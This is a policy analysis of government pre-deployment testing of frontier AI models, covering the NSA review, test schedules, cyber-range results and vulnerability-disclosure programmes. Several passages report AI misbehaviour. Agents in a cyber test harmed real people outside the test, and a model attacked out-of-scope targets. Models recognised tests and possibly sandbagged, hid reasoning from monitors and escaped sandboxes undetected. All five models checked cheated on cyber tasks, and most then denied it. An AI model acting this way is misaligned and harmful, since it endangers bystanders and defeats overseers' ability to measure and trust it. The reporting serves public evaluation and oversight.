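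The argument for giving the NSA the job is that it has the expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models in this way, which seems too strong, since CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May. But CAISI is tiny, and the NSA's classified knowledge of real attacks should make its cyber tests more realistic.

The NSA also learns about capabilities outside the formal review. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA published a warning in early December. The companies were reporting a research result and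 had no model to hand over, so a review that started 30 days before a product launch would have been a poor way to learn about it. Their voluntary notice gave officials several months before the public knew.

### CAISI moves towards the White House

CAISI lost much of its public role over the same months. On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, so the pause was either incomplete or slow to take effect.

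Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre continue its work and publish where possible. He supported the NSA's involvement but pointed to CAISI's public reports on security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The case for keeping such reports secret is especially weak, because anyone can download the models and an American company choosing software benefits from knowing their flaws.

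On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and by 12 October the centre's name had changed from CAISI to CAISSI. That day Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce.

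*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, described the arrangement as informal, citing two former officials. The centre had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had lost two directors since April. The first lasted only days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

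Some people quoted in the report thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It might also get test results to decision-makers faster, which matters a lot in a 30-day review. Critics feared officials would soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Nobody has produced an example of this, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would have no way to notice one.

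### The September accord and the December deadlines

On the day he changed the terminology, Trump also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and that its "four layers of controls and auditing" involve outside assessors and supervision by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

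The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, chairs it. Emil Michael is building the task force a reporting system that should give early warning of hacks, security breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first meeting produced no new rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

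In early December the task force agreed on dates with the six signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX as a signatory in place of xAI. News coverage often confuses these commitments with the testing framework, which has a different function.

| Measure | Date | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | Framework finished by 1 August 2026 | Early government access |
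| Michael's reporting system | No public date | Notice of incidents |
| Internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Internal controls |
| External auditor hired | 31 December 2026 | Outside checks on internal controls |
| Timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Internal controls |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Internal controls |
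| Meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Internal controls |

None of the five December commitments gives officials the date of a training run or a copy of a model. They could still be useful. An auditor might find that a company's tests are careless, for example, and good internal records would help officials if they later got access. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor by the 31 December deadline and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

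The accord and the CAISI testing agreements also have different members, so a company's participation in one is poor evidence that it participates in the other. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not among the accord's six signatories, while Nvidia signed the accord without having announced a testing agreement.

### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions. Developers could train models on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and perhaps which American systems it thinks are weak. Whether to hide the exact threshold is a harder question. A company that knew the threshold could aim just below it, but developers need some idea of where it lies to plan a release.

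These reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as whom a developer should contact or how a company can dispute a result. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official who explained the decision to Axios gave no security reason, saying only that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. Cairncross's argument that any regulation would be out of date within 48 hours supports revising the rules often rather than hiding them.

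Outsiders cannot catch mistakes in a secret evaluation. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 50. A model solves 60, but a fault in the testing software records 15 of those as failures, so the model scores 45 and is not designated. If the method were public, an independent laboratory could run similar tasks, get a much higher score and ask why. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a hidden evaluation cannot help people learn what went wrong with a model.

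People who otherwise agree on little have criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, fears a "de facto licensing regime" worse than anything under Biden. ARI, which wants stronger rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, wants a civilian agency in charge whose decisions people can see and question. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so an ally like the United Kingdom could not tell whether to expect early access through Washington or arrange its own.

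### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests keeping the classified process but adding outside checks. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error. It also objects that there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings access to the most advanced models.

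The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors to do the testing. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use after an outside assessment.

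This would protect the test questions while giving the NSA a competent critic. But the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. Their reports should therefore also go to a congressional committee. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and resources. Even five extra days would equal a sixth of a 30-day review. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance, then repeating only the tests on which a model scores close to the threshold.

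The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. For instance, NIST might accept companies that maintain widely used software and can issue a patch within days, or power grid operators that can keep a model secure. Published criteria would let a small software company see whether it qualified and prevent a large one from relying on its contacts in the White House. The list of successful applicants could stay secret if publishing it would attract thieves. This is the easier of the two reforms because NIST could write the criteria without knowing anything about the classified tests.

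## Testing a model before the deadline

Officials have to complete the same steps whether they have a model for five days or thirty. US AISI (the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor) and UK AISI (2024) described those steps after their first joint test, which was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff began with trial runs on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that held the model back. They then adjusted their instructions and software, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote a report.

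The institutes said only that they had the model for a "limited period". SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, gave exact dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received OpenAI's model on 26 October, 22 days before the public release, and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received new versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

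The schedule below is a rough estimate based on those dates and on testers' published running times. It assumes that the tests already exist and that the team has enough people to run agent tasks and expert red-teaming at the same time.

| Stage | With 30 days | With 14 days | With 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the model and check the version | 1 day | 1 day | Half a day |
| Set up tools and fix faults | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
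| Automated question sets | 2 days | 1 day | Half a day |
| Long agent tasks and expert red-teaming | 7 days | 5 days, with fewer attempts | 2 days, on one subject |
| Comparison with earlier models | 2 days, with new runs | Stored results only | Stored results only |
| Review of records and report | 5 days | 3 days | 1 day, for a short note |
| Developer's reply and retest | 5 days | 2 days | After release |
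| Spare time for a new version | 5 days | None | None |

### What happens at each stage

On the first day, the team confirms which version it has, which safeguards are off and how much it can use the model. Then it connects the model to tools. In the joint tests, the institutes' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The team spends three days on trial runs because the model will fail tasks it could have done if the software doesn't process its commands correctly.

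Question sets are quick because a computer can mark them, but agent tasks take much longer. On UK AISI's hardest simulated network, successful attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. At that rate, twelve attempts run one after another would take nearly eight days, so testers have to run them in parallel. Meanwhile, specialists question the model by hand and follow up on odd answers that a fixed test would miss.

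Even a short early note to the developer is useful because it leaves more time to fix problems before release. SecureBio found that one version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused a certain type of dangerous biology request, though versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. OpenAI had 18 days between the preliminary findings and the release. If SecureBio had waited for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days.

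With five days, a team should probably test the subject that worries officials most and drop the rest. It can still discover that a model is dangerous, because one verified success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it. It can't learn much from a failure, which may only mean that the team ran out of time. With 14 days, it can cover several subjects but has to give up most repeated attempts and new runs of older models. With 30 days, it has time for a proper retest. Even then, it can't observe how customers use the model, which the two institutes said would support firmer conclusions.

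These estimates assume nothing goes wrong with the test environment. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the test. The agents had internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and OpenAI said their cyber filters were off. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring, and resumed most testing around 1 October. The pause therefore lasted at least four weeks, about as long as a full American review.

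### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. For biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which its creators had given to PhD-level experts. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. The most important result came when the model had tools and beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

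Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), but the public did not see them until 19 November. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

Before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that was bad at using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software and ran the full set of tests, but some faults remained, so they ran all the tests again. Experts from CISA and the NSA also read the records of the model's attempts at the American cyber tasks.

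Those tasks came from Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking challenges. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 18 of the 40 (45%) at least once, while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). The standard error on the 45% was about eight percentage points, so the improvement was suggestive but not conclusive. On UK AISI's 47 challenges, o1 did slightly worse than the best earlier model at the easiest level (79% against 90%) and matched it at the next level (46%). The faults may explain part of this, and the institutes acknowledged that a version better at using tools might score higher.

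Neither report indicates that the developer changed its release because of the tests, and both warn against reading the results as a judgement that a model is safe to release. The joint tests were more useful as practice, since the two governments learned how to run each other's kind of test under a real deadline.

### Testing safeguards in 2025

In 2025 government testers had a clearer effect on developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both bodies tested several versions of its filter system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The weaknesses they found helped the company improve the filters. CAISI also found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In both cases testers told the developer about flaws it did not know of and could fix without delaying a product for months.

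Safeguards generally became harder to defeat. UK AISI's specialists needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

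UK AISI also tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased snapshot of Opus 4.5 would act against their instructions. It worked on more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it had many earlier models to compare with new ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, but has not disclosed for how long. One of its two kinds of test was a set of short "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

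The harder test was the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network, or cyber range, that UK AISI later used to compare open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

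The range had no security staff, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not tell whether it would succeed against good defences.

Anthropic's own tests had already shown that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company had its own plan for a limited release. The British test gave governments an independent measurement on a scale they knew, which was useful because officials otherwise had to rely on the claims of a company with a product to promote. There is no public evidence that the test changed the release.

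OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched these results. UK AISI published its assessment on 30 April, a week after the model reached paying customers. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest short challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The difference is too small to rank the two models, but the scores show that the ability was not unique to one company.

### Zero Energy and the other tests of late 2026

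UK AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges had a deliberate weak route for the model to find, but this one had none. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

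| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

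Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range had no security team and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The cyber safeguards were also off, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. The result is still strong evidence of a large jump in ability, because an older model failed every time on the same range.

The Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. UK AISI may have had access to the model for longer than the tests took, but finishing its hardest test four days before launch left very little time to investigate an unexpected result. The results didn't surprise OpenAI, which had already put GPT-6 Astra in its "critical" category, partly because that model had found two previously unknown flaws by itself, as SecurityWeek reported. UK AISI's results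 supported the company's rating of both models.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute also ran a test with no real network. A language model simulated the test environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect anyone outside. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, when given an ordinary cyber test, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Simulation is a sensible precaution after the August incident, though a model may behave differently if it notices that the environment is fake.

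Governments have reported much less about biology. UK AISI's 2025 report found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond PhD level, and that agents with tools were increasingly useful for biological design, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 the institute examined whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters for any plan to protect people by restricting access to those tools.

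In SecureBio's more recent private testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts averaged about 22%. Asked to recreate biological AI tools from research papers, a version without biological safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two of five knowledge tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

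### What testers had and what changed

| Model | Time with the model | Access | Known effect | Did the developer already know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | "Limited period" | Version before release | None | Unclear |
| o1, 2024 | "Limited period" | Early version with some safeguards missing | None | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Not public | Several versions of the filters | Better filters | No, for at least some weaknesses |
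| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not public | Early access | None | Yes, in outline |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 (behaviour test) | Not public | Cyber filters off | None | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 (Zero Energy) | 4 days of testing | Cyber safeguards off | None | Yes, according to its own rating |

The published tests of cyber ability mostly confirmed what developers had found, while the tests of safeguards led to fixes. But published cases are a poor sample, because a test that made a company drop a model would be among the least likely to be published.

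Access was also unreliable. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The institute has since tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, but a gap like this interrupts the series of comparisons that makes its results useful.

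### Why a result may understate a model

Weak tools are the simplest reason. Testers have only days to learn how to get the best from a model, while customers have months. In 2024 the two institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and an attacker after something valuable might spend far more.

Testers may also allow too few attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, five attempts will produce at least one success only about 10% of the time:

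1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.10

With 100 attempts, the chance is about 87% if the attempts are independent, but real attempts are less so. On Cybench, o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts and solved 45% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. It would have solved almost all of them if they had been equally hard, but it could do some fairly reliably and others hardly ever, so more attempts helped less than the formula implies. Longer attempts can help more. UK AISI stopped Mythos Preview after 100 million tokens on each range attempt, while its performance was still rising.

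Testing an unfinished version can also mislead officials. UK AISI tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's announcement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer snapshot completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved, and officials relying on the April report would have had outdated information by May.

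Some models can recognise when they are being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Some of the model's biology scores also fell slightly. Mowshowitz raises the possibility of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly, though he worries more about sandbagging in general than about these scores. The scores alone can't show whether the model was sandbagging or whether the drop has an innocent explanation, such as later training that concentrated on other skills.

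Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a good way for testers to look into this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, finds that it is becoming less reliable. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also decide to fail a test without leaving a trace. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

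In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works, but a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behavior than it was two years ago.

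Test results can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in a badly hidden file has not shown that it can break into anything, so someone has to read the records of surprising successes as well as surprising failures. This is a good reason to keep the five review days in the full schedule.

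### Forecasting from earlier models and unfinished versions

Testers can start before the finished model arrives by predicting what it will be able to do, usually by extending the trend from earlier models. UK AISI does this with the length of cyber task that models can complete, much as METR does with software tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over the five months from November to April, the first estimate implies growth of about 54% and the second about 109%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Both forecasts correctly predicted growth but underestimated its pace, so an official who used either to schedule defences would have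 been late.

Success on a whole range is especially hard to predict. If a model must succeed at all 32 steps of an attack and has a 90% chance at each, it will complete the range about 3% of the time. At 95%, it will do so 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump. Testers get more warning by counting completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 steps, half the total. The published failures of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy give no such warning, because a model that scores zero could be close to success or nowhere near it.

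With snapshots from partway through training, testers can fit a curve to the new model itself. One simple version is:

log(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a + b × log(C)

Here s is the share of tasks the model completes, C is the compute used so far, and a and b are numbers that testers estimate from the snapshots. If a model completes 20% of tasks a quarter of the way through pretraining and 27% at the halfway point, the curve predicts about 35% at the end. Testers should use at least three or four snapshots, because the curve can fit two points perfectly even if its predictions are wrong.

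The prediction covers only pretraining. If the model then learns to use hacking tools through reinforcement learning, it might complete 60% of the tasks. Testers can reduce this error by giving each snapshot a short, standard course of later training before they test it, or by adding to the prediction the improvement that the company's previous model gained from later training. Neither method will account for the effect of a new training technique.

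Government testers do not seem to have published any forecast from a half-trained model alongside the finished model's score, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate such forecasts are. When testers receive a snapshot, they could write down a predicted range for each major test, seal it, and later compare it with the final result. After five or six models, officials would know whether a forecast of 35% is usually followed by a final score of 30% to 40% or by anything up to 70%. Until then, using these forecasts to reserve staff and prepare harder tests would be safer than using them to tell anyone that a model will be harmless.

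## Passing the warning on and acting on it

Testers who find a dangerous ability in a model have to tell people who can act on it. Each extra person told can help but could also leak the finding, so it makes sense to start with those who can remove the danger and tell more people as fixes become available.

| Recipient | When to tell them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Within hours | Strengthen safeguards, limit accounts or postpone the release |
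| The cyber or health agency responsible | Within a day or so | Repeat the test and decide who else has to know |
| Allied governments | Soon after the country's own agency | Prepare operators who run the same software |
| Makers of vulnerable software | As soon as somebody confirms a flaw | Write a patch |
| Power companies, banks and hospitals | When there is a patch or a workaround | Install it, or disconnect exposed systems |
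| The public | When most operators are safe, or at once if attacks have begun | Update devices and watch for fraud |

Software companies already have a convention for the last step. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The wait after the patch matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

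Biological findings are harder to pass on. A health agency can alert laboratories and DNA suppliers, but it can't send them a patch, and a detailed public warning might teach someone the dangerous step. The United States has set up two routes for acting on early knowledge of AI capabilities, both for cybersecurity under Executive Order 14409. One is a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates their repair. The other is early release of a model to trusted partners, who use it to find flaws in their own systems. Officials who received an alarming biology result would have to arrange most of the response themselves.

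### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic told the public about Claude Mythos Preview's findings much earlier than the table suggests, but only in general terms. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The launch partners were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

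By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two worst grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all grades in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

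It gave much better figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
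| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the 530 serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic had sent some of these without checking them, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827.

Most of the delay came from work that people had to do. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already existed and write a report, and then a maintainer had to design the patch, which took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that could repair their own code moved much faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale.

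Anthropic also said that most of the 90-day period remained and that its count probably missed some fixes made without an announcement. Both are fair excuses for a count made in May. Luta Security, a company that advises on how to report software flaws, later complained that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports and that Anthropic had not updated its public dashboard since 22 May. A count from September would be a better test of the programme.

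The 90-day convention is also too slow for models like this one. A maintainer who received a report on 22 May had until 20 August before the details became public. But GPT-5.5, with similar cyber abilities, had been on sale since April, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after partners got Mythos Preview. Safeguards on both models gave maintainers some protection, but an attacker who got around them would not have had to wait for the details to be published.

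Governments mostly responded with meetings at first. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that on 21 April OpenAI demonstrated its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. Officials who wanted to use it had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. The following week the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups and discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

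The Defense Department had also made it harder for agencies to use Anthropic's models by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By early May the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around the label and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some of the government's defenders may therefore have been waiting for a model that JPMorganChase already had.

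President Trump signed the executive order 56 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the clearinghouse opened in July, at least 12 weeks after the announcement. The private partners had found most of their 10,000 flaws by then. Britain's AISI was quicker to publish an independent assessment, but its job was to measure the danger, and it could not repair software.

### The clearinghouse

The administration named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Defense Department. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritising reports. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped develop the platform for receiving them, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials also planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws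 themselves.

Suppose a bank, a hospital group and a cloud company all scan their systems and find the same flaw in a free software library. Without coordination, the library's one maintainer gets three reports, perhaps each describing the flaw differently. Gold Eagle should check the flaw, merge the reports, send the maintainer a single report and then tell everyone who uses the library about the patch.

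Finding the products affected by a software flaw can be very hard. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and CISA and private companies spent months finding the affected products, because few manufacturers document which open-source code they use. A clearinghouse that already had records of who uses which software could save weeks.

It is much less clear how well Gold Eagle works. The White House named no participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic had already pledged on 30 June to take part. There seem to be no public figures for flaws fixed. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even that would be useful because many reports are waiting.

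Participation is probably the biggest problem. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its own flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that getting industry to take part could be one of the main challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). Luta points out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants; outside researchers and attackers will keep finding the same flaws.

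Congress could help by preventing regulators from using a report to Gold Eagle as evidence against the company that sent it. A bank that reported a flaw would still be liable for leaving it unfixed afterwards. Because the Defense Department helps to run the programme, companies may also want a promise that the military will not keep a reported flaw for its own use. Otherwise, a manufacturer might reasonably prefer to fix the flaw without reporting it.

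### Early release to trusted partners

Trusted partners get the model itself, so they can search private code that they would not send to a government office. They can also start before officials have found any flaws.

| Early release in 2026 | Organisations with access | Who chose them | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | About 50, later about 200 | Anthropic | More than 10,000 serious flaws found |
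| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26 June | About 20 | OpenAI, with government approval | None |
| Claude Mythos 5, restored on 26 June | Over 100, all in the US | Anthropic and the government | None |

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted only 13 days, so its partners had little time to achieve much. Nearly all the evidence that this route works therefore comes from a programme that Anthropic started before the executive order.

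The government has taken a larger part in choosing partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials approved each name for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI said only that it had shared the names with them. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would both need explicit approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both accounts could be true if officials approve the partners but let the company decide whether to release the model.

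Critics object that selective access favours large companies and people with connections. The launch partners for Mythos Preview include some of the richest companies in the world. A partner can repair its products before smaller competitors know what to look for, and might also use the model to build new products. Investors in AI companies have a related complaint about case-by-case decisions on access, and told Axios they wanted rules instead (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

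The usual reply is that some organizations must get access first because defenders need a head start, and releasing the model to everyone at once would give attackers the same tool on the same day. If Microsoft repairs Windows or Mozilla repairs Firefox, hundreds of millions of people benefit without ever using the model. This argument justifies early access for those who can protect many others. It is much weaker for a company that mainly protects itself, and it doesn't justify using the model for ordinary product development.

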